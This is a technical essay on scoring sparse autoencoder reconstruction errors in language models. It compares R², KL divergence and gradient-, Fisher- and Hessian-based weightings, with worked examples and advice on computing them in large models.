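By 50 million tokens the reversal had gone, and both measures favoured the larger model, by 0.096 in R² and 0.009 in the loss score. mongoobi takes this tenfold gap as a sign of lasting distortion and proposes a gradient-weighted score to test the idea. The gap is weaker evidence than a lasting reversal would have been, because R² divides by total variance and the loss score divides by the original loss, so a difference of 0.1 in one need not match 0.1 in the other. At k = 16 the ratio is only about three. It is fair to conclude that the larger model's R² exaggerates its advantage, as one would expect in a layer where a single direction dominates the variance.

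The longer runs allow a comparison with a constant denominator. Training the k = 8 SAE on the 70M model for 50 million tokens instead of 10 million reduced the unexplained variance from 19.3 to 13.7 per cent, a drop of 29 per cent, and halved the loss increase from 66 to 33 per cent of the original loss. R² again changed in the right direction but understated the improvement.

### Errors of equal length

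Across models, the denominator of R² can explain a lot. On a single layer, an experimenter can test whether an error's direction matters by comparing errors of the same length. Two such errors at the same token add the same amount to the numerator of R², so R² does not reflect any difference in their effect on the output.

In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee ran this comparison on GPT-2 small, using published SAEs for the residual stream and about 2 million tokens of text. At each token, he took the original activation and added a random vector of the same length as the SAE's error. He then compared the KL divergence after patching in the SAE reconstructions with that after patching in the randomly shifted activations.

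The SAE errors had 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random ones, depending on the layer, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. For SAEs on the output of the attention heads, the range was 0.9 to 1.7.

Two controls rule out simple explanations. Shortening the original activation to the length of the reconstruction, without changing its direction, had almost no effect, so the shrinkage that comes from penalizing large latents is not the cause. SAE errors at neighbouring tokens could also add up while random errors cancel. When wesg changed only one token, both effects became smaller, but the SAE error still caused more than twice the KL divergence of the random error in nearly every case.

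This alone does not show that R² ranks SAEs wrongly. If every SAE's error were exactly three times as harmful as a random one, the factor would cancel from any comparison and R² would order the SAEs correctly. The ranking fails only if the factor varies, as it does between layers, from 2.2 to 4.5. This is another reason not to compare R² across layers. The experiment gives less information about how R² ranks two SAEs on the same layer.

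The random vectors may have been an unfair comparison. A vector drawn evenly from all directions spreads its squared length over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, including any that barely affect the model's output, a possibility raised in the post. If the model used only half of the dimensions and SAE errors stayed inside that half, half of a random error's squared length would have no effect, which would produce a factor of about two. A factor of 4.5 would require more than three quarters of the dimensions to be unused. In the comments on *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, one reader similarly suggested that later layers read the activation along particular feature directions and filter out small amounts of interference. Random noise would then fall below the threshold, while an SAE error would get through because it concentrates on a few features. A larger KL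 divergence could then even mean that the SAE has found the right directions. Gurnee replied that SAE errors should in that case always be among the most harmful, but many had about the same effect as noise.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* tested a fairer baseline. It drew two synthetic activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, scaled their difference to the length of the SAE error, and added it to the original activation. The resulting error points mostly along directions in which real activations vary. An earlier version of the baseline moved the activation towards a synthetic one, which also removes part of the original activation and so has a larger effect for a different reason.

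The covariance-matched baseline generally narrows the gap, by an amount that depends on the layer. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of sparsities had nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched errors.

This removes most of the reason to think that SAEs make unusually bad errors, but the assumption behind R² still fails. The random errors and the covariance-matched errors also had the same length, yet their effects on the output differed by a large factor. GPT-2 is much more sensitive in some directions than in others, and SAE errors mostly lie in the sensitive ones.

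In the two-direction example, a random error of length 1 would raise the loss by 0.25 nats on average. A covariance-matched error of the same length would raise it by only 0.05 nats, because ten elevenths of its squared length would lie along direction 1, where it does little harm. In GPT-2, however, covariance-matched errors do more damage than random ones. On average, then, GPT-2's loss is more sensitive along directions where its activations vary more. This supports using R², because squared-error training also prioritizes high-variance directions. Some low-variance directions may still matter a great deal, but they can't be typical of the model.

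R² and KL divergence can rank two SAEs on the same layer in opposite orders, at least if their training objectives differ. The same GPT-2 experiments included "end-to-end" SAEs, which are trained to minimize the KL divergence of the patched model. These generally have large squared errors but low KL divergence, so R² ranks them below ordinary SAEs that change the output more. Their training pushes error into directions that have little effect on the later layers.

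*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a milder reversal. At k = 64, a TopK SAE had a lower normalized error than RouteSAE (0.13 against 0.17) but a higher KL figure (109 against 83). Values this large can't be nats per token, so only their order is useful. The order was the same at every sparsity in the comparison. RouteSAE draws on several layers, so the two may not have reconstructed the same activations, and different denominators in the normalized error could account for some of the reversal. ReLU and Gated SAEs had much larger normalized errors, at 0.36, and much larger KL figures, around 650. Normalized error therefore misranked only the two designs with similar errors, and it still separated them from the much worse ones.

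The new design in the same paper shows that whether normalized error ranks an SAE correctly can depend on the reference metric. This SAE is designed to discard the part of the activation that does not help predict the next token. Its normalized error (0.24) and KL figure (495) are both much worse than TopK's, yet its patched loss is lower than the original model's. Normalized error therefore ranks the new SAE correctly if the reference is KL divergence, but ranks the best SAE as one of the worse ones if the reference is cross-entropy.

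### Splitting the error by predictability

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) give evidence in favour of squared error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error vector from the original activation. The prediction is the linear part of the error, and the remainder is the nonlinear part. The linear part accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the error's variance across the SAEs they tested.

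One might expect the two parts of the error to raise the model's loss by different amounts. The linear part could consist of features that a larger dictionary would eventually learn, while the nonlinear part seems harder to learn this way. At a fixed sparsity, larger dictionaries left the nonlinear part about the same size in the middle layers. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret.

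To measure the harm, they patched layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the SAE reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, so that only the other part remained. They then compared how much of the SAE's loss increase each correction removed with the size of the part added, measured by its average length and by the share of variance it recovered. For most of the SAEs, each part contributed to the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have contributed slightly more than expected.

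An evaluator could therefore have predicted the harm at this layer fairly well from the sizes of the two parts alone. This is the most direct support for squared error in the experiments so far, and it comes from larger models and better SAEs than the GPT-2 work. The result rules out a large systematic difference between predictable and unpredictable error, but it cannot show that all directions matter equally, because the split is coarse. Each part mixes many directions, and if both contain similar proportions of sensitive and insensitive directions, the harm will follow the size even when individual directions differ a hundredfold in sensitivity. In the two-direction example, two errors with squared components (2, 0.5) and (4, 1) would do harm exactly in proportion to their sizes.

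The equal-length comparison needs repeating on current models. A reader of Gurnee's post tried a similar comparison on attention and MLP outputs in the first two layers of GPT-2 and Pythia 70M, but matched cosine similarity instead of length. The result differed at one site, where random noise did a lot of damage, though the different matching method means the two results may be compatible. Papers from 2026 still cite the original measurement. Zaher and colleagues, for example, use it to argue that reconstruction error and effect on the output can diverge. They describe the pullback Fisher matrix as the natural way to measure that effect, but do not compute it for the Gemma 2 models they study. The case for weighting depends on how large the factor is for recent models and SAEs, because a factor close to one, or constant across SAEs, would leave little for a weighted score to improve.

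### Averaging over tokens

Two SAEs can have errors in the same directions and the same R² and still differ in loss, if their errors are distributed differently across tokens. Suppose the sensitivity is the same in every direction, but is 0.02 at 99 out of 100 tokens and 1 at the hundredth. SAE C has a squared error of 1 at every token. SAE D has a squared error of 0.9 at each of the 99 tokens and 10.9 at the hundredth. Both have a total squared error of 100 and therefore the same R², but the average loss increase is 0.015 nats for C and 0.063 nats for D.

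Gurnee's measurements suggest that real tokens do vary this much. He compared the effect of the SAE error at single tokens in layer 6 with the effects of 500 random errors of the same length. Many SAE errors had about the same effect as the average random error, and many had a far worse effect. The distribution of KL divergences over the whole text had shifted upwards, so the higher mean was not due to a few outliers. The size of the shift at any one token was hard to predict, and rare tokens were no worse than common ones. The best predictor he found was the excess KL divergence at other layers for the same token, which suggests that some contexts are difficult for SAEs throughout the model.

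Engels and colleagues found a similar consistency in the errors of SAEs of different widths. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the smaller SAE's squared error at each token, multiplied by a constant, predicted the larger SAE's squared error well. Larger SAEs therefore mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. If the loss is also sensitive to errors in those contexts, widening the SAE could raise the average R² while leaving much of the increase in loss. This experiment measured only the size of the errors, so whether the loss is sensitive to them remains an open question.

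Tokens with massive activations are an extreme case because they affect both the numerator and the denominator. In Qwen 2.5 7B they make up 1.9 per cent of tokens, but Delisle and Tan found that the squared error outside the top direction was 18 times larger on them than on ordinary tokens, so they contribute about a quarter of all such error. This error is still less than 0.3 per cent of the activations' squared length, so R² and relative error norm both make it look negligible. Training without the top direction cut the error by 88 per cent on these tokens and by 15 per cent on ordinary ones. The loss increase fell by 44 per cent, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that came from the tokens with massive activations, since both kinds of token improved.

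Scoring the rare tokens separately is a simple remedy. In the early and middle layers of the Qwen Scope SAEs, the fraction of variance left unexplained outside the top direction was between 92 and 220 times the overall fraction. Leaving out the 0.8 per cent of activations with extreme lengths reduced that ratio to about 1.03, so those few tokens almost entirely accounted for the dominant direction in these SAEs' scores. The remedy is less simple in other models, where excluding the first position does not always work. It is enough in Llama 3.1 8B, where the top direction's share of the variance falls from 97 to 3 per cent, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share is still 99.7 per cent afterwards, because massive activations also occur at later positions.

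## Choosing a weighting: gradient, Fisher or Hessian

The two-direction example assumed sensitivities of 0.01 and 1. In a real model, an evaluator has to compute them from the derivatives of the later layers. Several possible weightings come from the Taylor expansion of the loss, gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ plus a remainder. Some approximate the change in loss on the actual next token, and others approximate the KL divergence. The squared gradient term (gᵀδ)² is a common choice, but on a single token it approximates neither.

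A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the differences. Suppose the original model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and an SAE's error changes their logits by Δz = (0.1, −0.1, 0). For small errors Δz is Jδ, so most of the candidates need only p and Δz. The loss when token y comes next is −z_y + ln Σ_v exp(z_v), so the exact loss change is

ln Σ_v p_v exp(Δz_v) − Δz_y = 0.05315 − Δz_y

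| Next token | Exact loss change | gᵀδ | gᵀδ plus half the Fisher form | (gᵀδ)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.04685 | −0.05 | −0.04675 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.15315 | 0.15 | 0.15325 | 0.0225 |
| C | 0.05315 | 0.05 | 0.05325 | 0.0025 |
| Average under p | 0.00315 | 0 | 0.00325 | 0.0065 |

When the next token is drawn from p, the exact loss change averages 0.00315 nats, which is the KL divergence. Half the Fisher form, explained below, is 0.00325 nats whichever token comes next.

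### The signed gradient term

Multiplying the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits by Δz gives

gᵀδ = Σ_v p_v Δz_v − Δz_y

This is the average logit change under p, here 0.05, minus the logit change of the actual next token. If that token is A, its logit has risen by more than the average, so the loss falls.

On a single token, this is the best simple estimate of the loss change, within 0.004 nats of the exact value in all three rows. It is linear in δ, so an evaluator can split it among the components of the error and see which ones raised the loss on that token. But it is a poor score for an SAE, because the values have different signs and cancel. In the example they average to exactly zero, although the error has changed the predictions.

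Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, describes the same cancellation for errors in a model's weights, which arise when engineers round the weights to a few bits. For activations, if the next token has true frequencies r, the average signed term in a given context is

Σ_v r_v (Σ_u p_u Δz_u − Δz_v) = Σ_v (p_v − r_v) Δz_v

The average of gᵀδ, as derived earlier, is the expected loss increase minus the KL divergence. With r = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) it is 0.02 nats, six times the KL divergence. With r = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) it is −0.02 nats, and the same error lowers the expected loss. For small errors, this average therefore mostly measures whether the error happens to worsen or correct the model's mistakes.

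### Why KL divergence starts at second order

The patched probabilities are q_v = p_v exp(Δz_v) / Σ_u p_u exp(Δz_u). Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives an exact formula:

KL(p‖q) = ln Σ_v p_v exp(Δz_v) − Σ_v p_v Δz_v

The first term, expanded in powers of Δz, begins with the average logit change, and the second term subtracts exactly that. What remains starts with half the variance of the logit change under p:

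KL(p‖q) = ½ Var_p(Δz) + ⅙ (third central moment of Δz) + …

In the example, the variance is 0.009 − 0.05² = 0.0065, so the leading term is 0.00325 nats. The third central moment is −0.0006, which lowers the total by 0.0001 to the exact value of 0.00315 nats.

Grosse (2013), in *Fisher information*, suggests defining Fisher information as the second derivative of the KL divergence, because it is hard to see from the usual formulas what it measures. He also notes that KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) have the same second derivative where the distributions match. In the example, the two divergences are 0.00315 and 0.00305 nats, so which direction a paper used matters little when errors are small.

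The variance is the Fisher form, ΔzᵀFΔz with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero because it leaves the softmax output unchanged. A change of 0.1 in the logit of a token with probability 0.001 contributes about 0.000005 nats. The same logit change also matters less when the model is confident. With p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the example's Δz would give 0.00025 nats, 13 times less than the earlier value. The weighting therefore varies between tokens even where J does not, and neither R² nor any single fixed matrix can reproduce this variation.

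Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, assumes for the second-order expansion that every token has a probability above zero. Softmax guarantees this in exact arithmetic, but very small probabilities can round to zero in low precision.

Replacing Δz by Jδ turns the Fisher form into a score for the activation error:

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀF(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀFJ

The pullback Fisher matrix G depends on the activation through both J and p, so it differs from token to token. Zaher and colleagues note that its rank is at most V − 1, where V is the vocabulary size, or the rank of J if that is smaller. An error along a direction that J maps to zero has no first-order effect on the logits, so it scores zero. Zaher and colleagues call the difference between this measure and the usual SAE training loss an "objective-metric mismatch".

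To include an error's effect on later positions, the evaluator sums JᵀFJ over all affected predictions, where J is the Jacobian from h to that prediction's logits. The summed matrix G gives a quadratic approximation to the total KL divergence from patching that one position. Computing δᵀGδ separately for each position still omits interactions between errors at different positions.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, checked the formula on 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The measured KL divergence was 0.948 to 1.224 times the value predicted without fitting a scale factor, with a median ratio of 1.000. The perturbations were small and artificial, so the result confirms the derivation but does not show how well the formula works for the larger errors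 of real SAEs.

### What the Hessian adds

The KL divergence compares two whole distributions, while the Hessian H describes the loss on one particular next token. Applying the chain rule twice splits it into two parts:

H = JᵀFJ + Σ_v (p_v − [v = y]) ∇²z_v

Here [v = y] is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others, and ∇²z_v is the matrix of second derivatives of logit v with respect to h. The first part is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits and treats the later layers as linear. The second part contains the curvature of the later layers.

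For softmax cross-entropy the Gauss–Newton matrix is exactly G. In −z_y + ln Σ_v exp(z_v), the label y appears only in a linear term, which has no second derivative. The second derivatives of the other term are diag(p) − ppᵀ, whatever the label. The Fisher matrix starts from a different definition, the average outer product of logit gradients when the label is drawn from p, but the sum gives the same result:

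Σ_y p_y (p − e_y)(p − e_y)ᵀ = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where e_y is the vector with a 1 at y. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, proves the equality for a wider class of losses that includes squared error. *FishBack* states it for activations. Evaluators can therefore regard papers that use "Gauss–Newton" and "Fisher" for this loss as using the same matrix, provided that softmax counts as part of the loss and the Fisher labels come from the model.

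The extra part of the Hessian can give it negative eigenvalues. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and the later layers turn a one-dimensional activation h into the logit difference s = h + h²/2. At h = 0, the slope and second derivative of s are both 1, each token has probability 0.5, and G is 0.25.

- If A comes next, the Hessian is 0.25 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25.
- If B comes next, it is 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.
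- The average of the two is 0.25, which is G.

For δ = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.0511 nats when A comes next. The gradient term plus the Hessian term gives a fall of 0.0513, and replacing H with G gives 0.0488. The Hessian is more accurate here, as it should be for the loss on a known token. The KL divergence is 0.00138 nats, and half the quadratic form in G gives 0.00125. Using H instead gives −0.00125 or +0.00375, depending on which token comes next.

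The third bullet holds generally. If the next token is drawn from p, the factor p_v − [v = y] averages to zero for every v, so the average Hessian is exactly G. For a model whose probabilities match the true frequencies, the gradient term and the curvature of the later layers therefore both drop out of the expected loss increase. The full Hessian adds little to a score averaged over many tokens, and what it does add comes from the same calibration errors that make the signed term noisy.

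The extra part is also zero wherever the logits are a linear function of h. Martens observes that ReLU networks have no curvature of this kind except at the points where a unit switches on or off. His argument concerns weights, where it needs some qualification because weights in different layers multiply each other, but it holds without qualification for activations in a plain ReLU network. In transformers, ∇²z_v is generally nonzero because attention multiplies functions of the activations together, normalisation layers divide activations by their scale, and many feed-forward layers use smooth activation functions.

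*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) gives a bound on the gap between the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix that shrinks as the prediction residuals get smaller and as the network gets smoother. For one token, the absolute residuals sum to Σ_v |p_v − [v = y]| = 2(1 − p_y). This sum is 0.2 for a token the model predicted with probability 0.9 and 1.98 for one it predicted with probability 0.01, so the gap can be largest at tokens to which the model gave low probability.

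Martens gives two reasons to prefer the Gauss–Newton matrix in optimisation, and both apply reasonably well to evaluation. First, the loss is convex in the logits and has a lower bound, so negative curvature cannot continue for long in any direction, and a formula that extrapolates it can predict large improvements that never happen. Second, different tokens' contributions to the Gauss–Newton form all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel, and their average is easier to estimate from a small sample. If the Hessian were used as an error score, some nonzero errors would also score better than a perfect reconstruction.

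### The squared gradient and the empirical Fisher

Squaring gᵀδ removes the cancellation, and an evaluator can compute the square from one stored gradient per token. However, the result is in nats squared, so it doesn't measure the change in loss. It also gives tokens A and C the same score of 0.0025, although the loss falls by 0.047 nats on A and rises by 0.053 on C. When δ is small, halving it halves the loss change on a single token but divides the squared term by four.

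The squared term also depends on which token came next. In the example it is 0.0025, 0.0225 or 0.0025, and only its average under p, 0.0065, equals the Fisher form. It can also be zero when patching changes the predicted probabilities. If the logit change is (0, 0.1, −0.2) and A comes next, the signed term and its square are both zero, but half the Fisher form is 0.003 nats because patching has moved probability from C to B.

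Averaging (gᵀδ)² over labels drawn from the model gives the true Fisher form, while averaging over the tokens that actually came next gives the empirical Fisher form. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial with code, identifies this choice of labels as the only difference between the two. The names are used inconsistently, so a reader has to check where the labels came from. Kunstner and colleagues found that some machine learning papers call the empirical version simply "the Fisher", while many statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the version with real inputs and model-drawn labels.

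In the example, the empirical Fisher form is 0.0025 + 0.02r_B, where r_B is the true frequency of token B. If B follows 20 per cent of the time, as the model predicts, the form gives the correct value of 0.0065. At 40 per cent it gives 0.0105, which is 62 per cent too high, and at 5 per cent it gives 0.0035, which is 46 per cent too low. The model's output distributions, and therefore the KL divergence, are the same in all three cases.

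Kunstner and colleagues answer two arguments for treating the empirical Fisher as a measure of curvature.

The first argument is that the empirical Fisher is itself a Gauss–Newton matrix. This is true if softmax counts as part of the network and only −ln b, where b is the probability of the correct token, counts as the loss. The second derivative of −ln b is 1/b², the square of its first derivative, so the Gauss–Newton formula reduces to ggᵀ. But this split puts the curvature of softmax in the term that the formula drops. That term need not shrink when the model fits well, because the derivative of −ln b is never zero.

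The second argument is that a well-trained model's probabilities approach the true ones, so the two matrices converge. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes this argument to a group who wanted to avoid the extra computation the true Fisher requires, and notes that the empirical version is still common in that field despite the warnings. Kunstner and colleagues reply that convergence requires a model that can represent the true distribution and enough data to find it. High accuracy is not enough, since in their logistic regression examples the empirical Fisher failed for the models with at least 85 per cent accuracy and worked for the one with 73 per cent. A large network can also fit its training data almost perfectly, which makes the individual gradients, and hence the empirical Fisher, nearly zero.

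Suppose a language model chooses between two tokens and gives one of them a probability of 0.99. The true Fisher with respect to the logit difference is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The squared gradient is 0.0001 when the expected token follows and 0.98 when the other one does. If the model is calibrated, the average of these, which is the empirical Fisher, is also 0.0099, but 99 per cent of it comes from 1 per cent of the tokens. On a passage that the model has memorised, the unexpected token never appears, so the empirical Fisher is 99 times too small. The second objection is therefore most serious for text from the training set, and evaluators who use the empirical Fisher should compute it on held-out text. Even there, the estimate is noisy when predictions are confident.

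Kunstner and colleagues recommend drawing one label per example from the model's own distribution, which gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. The estimate is still noisy, because labels drawn from a calibrated model vary as much as real ones. If the error δ is known, computing the variance of the logit change under p removes the need for labels.

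Their third line of criticism concerns optimisation and mostly does not apply to weighting reconstruction errors. Some optimisers multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, and with the empirical version the steps become too large where the gradients are small. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, attribute this to the method's aim of reducing the loss on every example by the same amount, however well the model already fits it. They instead scale each example's reduction by the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to its logits. In fine-tuning tests on T5 and a vision transformer, their steps were closer to the exact Fisher-based steps than those from either the empirical Fisher or the Fisher with one sampled label per example.

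An SAE score uses the matrix, not its inverse, so it doesn't have this problem and the repair may not help it. Ignoring the small damping term that optimisers add, the method amounts to dividing each (gᵀδ)² by the squared length of that token's logit gradient. In the three-token example, this gives 0.018, 0.020 and 0.002. Their average under p is 0.017, which is much closer to the plain squared logit change, 0.02, than to the Fisher form, 0.0065. This fits the paper's motivation, since the rescaling imitates an algorithm based on JᵀJ, which leaves out F and so weights all logit changes equally. Wu and colleagues also suggest their method as a better general approximation to the Fisher matrix, but an evaluator who wants to predict KL divergence should test that before using it.

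Another response is to describe the empirical Fisher as the second moment of the gradient, as Kunstner and colleagues suggest, rather than as curvature. *Less is MoE* (2026), a paper on removing parts of language models, calls it the variance of the first-order loss change, which is the same thing when the average change is zero. Xu uses the mean squared first-order change to measure how much individual token losses move, so that increases and decreases don't cancel. The empirical Fisher measures this well. In the example, with labels that follow p, the square root of 0.0065 is 0.081 nats, which matches the typical size of the exact loss changes. An evaluator can defend (gᵀδ)² as an estimate of how much patching changes individual losses, but using it to estimate KL divergence requires the model to be calibrated.

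Xu also derives a simpler weighting by assuming that the gradient's direction is unrelated to the error's and equally likely to be any of d directions. Then (gᵀδ)² averages to ‖g‖²‖δ‖²/d, so each token gets a single weight. This could correct for errors that fall on sensitive tokens but not for errors in sensitive directions, which the GPT-2 experiments with errors of equal length suggest matter a lot.

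### A Fisher-weighted R²

The Fisher form also gives a version of R², in which G replaces the identity in both the numerator and the denominator:

R²_G = 1 − E[δᵀGδ] / E[(h − μ)ᵀG(h − μ)]

The averages run over tokens, with G computed separately at each one. In the two-direction example, the denominator is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × 1 = 2. SAE A has a numerator of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 and scores 0.98. SAE B has a numerator of 1 and scores 0.5. This correctly ranks A above B, whereas ordinary R² reversed them. An SAE that dropped direction 1 would also score 0.5, which is correct because dropping that direction raises the loss by the same amount as SAE B does.

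If the errors are small, the numerator is about twice the average KL divergence from patching. The denominator cannot be assumed to approximate twice the KL divergence from replacing every activation with the mean, because h − μ is not a small perturbation. If an SAE has an ordinary R² of 0.96, its typical error is a fifth as long as the typical distance to the mean. Multiplying a step by five multiplies the quadratic term by 25 and the third-order remainder by 125, so the remainder, which the formula ignores, becomes five times larger relative to the quadratic term. Tokens with massive activations are much further from the mean, and a few of them could supply most of the denominator. A score of 0.98 therefore does not mean that the SAE preserves 98 per cent of any quantity measurable at the output.

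This does not affect the ranking of SAEs evaluated on the same layer and text, because they share a denominator. For other purposes, ½E[δᵀGδ] is a better number to report because it is in nats and an evaluator can check it against patching results. An evaluator who wants a fraction can divide it by the KL divergence measured when each activation is replaced with the mean.

Under ordinary squared error, the mean is the best constant output, so an R² of zero means that an SAE does no better than a constant. The weighted version also loses this property when G varies between tokens, because the best constant is then E[G]⁻¹E[Gh], which lies closer to the activations at sensitive tokens. Suppose half of the activations in a one-dimensional layer are 0 with a sensitivity of 1, and the other half are 10 with a sensitivity of 9. The mean is 5, and the denominator, its average weighted error, is 125.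 An SAE that always outputs 9, the best constant, has an average weighted error of 45, so it scores 1 − 45/125 = 0.64 without using its input.

Using one average matrix E[G] for every token would restore this property and make the score easier to compute, but it would ignore differences between tokens. In the earlier example with SAEs C and D, where one token in a hundred was very sensitive, the average sensitivity is 0.0298. With that average, the estimated loss increase would be 0.015 nats for both SAEs, although D's true increase is 0.063 nats.

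### Changing the coordinates

Suppose someone replaces every activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and changes the later layers so that they first multiply by A⁻¹. The model's predictions stay the same. The error becomes Aδ, the Jacobian becomes JA⁻¹, and the pullback Fisher matrix becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀGA⁻¹. The factors of A cancel:

(Aδ)ᵀ (A⁻¹)ᵀGA⁻¹ (Aδ) = δᵀGδ

The squared length of the error changes from δᵀδ to δᵀAᵀAδ, and the two are equal for every δ only if A is a rotation or reflection. R² can therefore change even when the reconstruction has the same effect on the output. In the two-direction example, measuring direction 1 in units ten times as large reduces its variance from 100 to 1 and SAE A's squared error from 4 to 0.04. The ordinary R² is then 0.98 for SAE A and 0.5 for SAE B, which reverses their original ranking.

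These are also the Fisher-weighted scores, because the new units make the model equally sensitive in both directions. Grosse describes the general version for the parameters of a distribution. Multiplying by the square root of the Fisher matrix stretches the sensitive directions and shrinks the insensitive ones. Half the squared distance then approximates the KL divergence, but only near one point. Since G differs between tokens, no single rescaling of the activations would usually make ordinary R² correct everywhere.

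Picozzi tested the invariance by applying random stretches that left each model's behaviour unchanged. As the stretching increased, comparisons between models based on their activations got steadily worse, while those based on their outputs stayed constant to machine precision. Fisher-based steering methods often add a small regularising matrix to G before inverting it, which can break the invariance. In a related test, Picozzi found that the steering direction was unchanged to within 10⁻¹² when this matrix was transformed along with the activations, but changed substantially when the matrix was reset to the identity. An SAE score of the form δᵀGδ + α‖δ‖² would depend on the coordinates for the same reason.

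A transformer's coordinates are arguably not arbitrary, because its normalisation layers usually divide by a Euclidean length. But evaluators do change coordinates in practice when they centre or rescale activations before training an SAE. This can change R², as with OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but δᵀGδ at each token stays the same, as long as G and δ use the same coordinates and the evaluator undoes any rescaling with the same scale factor used to apply it.

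### Which weighting fits which question

The Fisher form is the natural default for comparing SAEs because it estimates KL divergence and doesn't need labels or calibration. The other weightings suit narrower questions or limited compute.

| Weighting | What it estimates | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| ‖δ‖² | Size of the error; proportional to KL divergence only if sensitivity is the same in every direction and at every token | As a baseline, or when no derivatives are available |
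| gᵀδ | First-order loss change on the token that came next | To explain a loss change on one token; averages cancel |
| (gᵀδ)², averaged over real next tokens | Mean squared first-order loss change; about twice the KL divergence if the model is calibrated | When stored gradients on held-out text are all that is available |
| (gᵀδ)², averaged over tokens drawn from the model | Twice the KL divergence, without bias for small errors but with noise | When gradients are easy to compute but Jδ is not |
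| ‖g‖²‖δ‖²/d | The squared gradient term if error and gradient directions are unrelated | To correct for sensitive tokens only |
| gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ | Loss change on the token that came next, to second order | To predict losses on individual tokens accurately |
| ½δᵀGδ (Fisher or Gauss–Newton) | KL divergence, in nats | To compare SAEs or locate the harmful part of an error |
| Fisher-weighted R² | The Fisher form relative to a fixed reference for the layer | To rank SAEs on one layer on a familiar scale |

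## Computing the weighted error in a large model

The Fisher form δᵀGδ contains a d × d matrix G that differs from token to token. In a model with d = 4,096, such as Llama 3 8B, G has about 16.8 million entries and takes 67 MB in 32-bit precision, so storing it for a million tokens would take 67 TB. Evaluators can avoid forming G because they already know δ, and the score depends on G only through the product Gδ. It is harder to use less computation than patching, which gives the exact KL divergence with one extra run of the layers after h (a "partial pass").

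### A single known error

The exact score takes four steps.

1. Run the original model and keep h and the next-token probabilities p at every position.
2. Pass h through the SAE and compute δ = ĥ − h.
3. Carry δ through the later layers to get the first-order logit change Δz = Jδ. Forward-mode automatic differentiation does this by computing, alongside each intermediate value, how fast that value changes as h moves along δ.
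4. At each position, compute the mean logit change m = Σ_v p_v Δz_v and then the score ½ Σ_v p_v (Δz_v − m)².

In step 3, each linear layer multiplies two vectors by its weights instead of one. Attention needs slightly more computation, because both factors in its products change. The extra work is about one partial pass, the same as for patching, so an evaluator who only wants one number for one SAE saves no computation over patching.

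Forward mode is also not always available. *FishBack*, which uses the pullback Fisher matrix to steer models with 8 billion parameters, avoids it because it conflicts with the fused attention and normalisation routines that large models rely on. It uses a central difference instead:

Jv ≈ [f(h + εv) − f(h − εv)] / 2ε, with ε = 10⁻⁴

Here f is the function computed by the later layers. Evaluating the formula takes two partial passes, twice as many as patching, which is the one-sided version of the same formula with ε = 1 and v = δ.

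The exact method is more useful when the evaluator wants to know how much each part of the error contributes to the score. Backpropagating the vector FΔz, whose entries are p_v(Δz_v − m), from the logits to h gives Gδ. If the error is a sum of components c₁, c₂ and so on, the share of component cᵢ is cᵢᵀGδ, and the shares add up to δᵀGδ. One forward and one backward calculation are therefore enough to divide the score among any number of components. A share can be negative, which means the component partly cancels the rest of the error.

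If the evaluator carries the errors at all positions through the model together, the calculation includes their effects on later positions. The logit change at position t is Σ_{s≤t} J_ts δ_s, where δ_s is the error at position s and J_ts is the Jacobian from the activation at position s to the logits at position t. To second order in the KL divergence, this accounts for all effects carried forward by attention and all interactions between errors, so the right reference is a run patched at all positions. To isolate the effect of one δ_s, the evaluator sets the others to zero, which takes one run per position, as it does with patching.

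Low precision can ruin the calculation in two places. One is the variance in step 4, if it is computed as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Suppose the error raises every logit by about 10, which has no effect on the probabilities, and the true variance is 0.0065. The mean square is then about 100.0065, which both common 16-bit formats round to 100, so the computed variance is zero. Subtracting the mean first, in 32-bit precision, avoids the problem.

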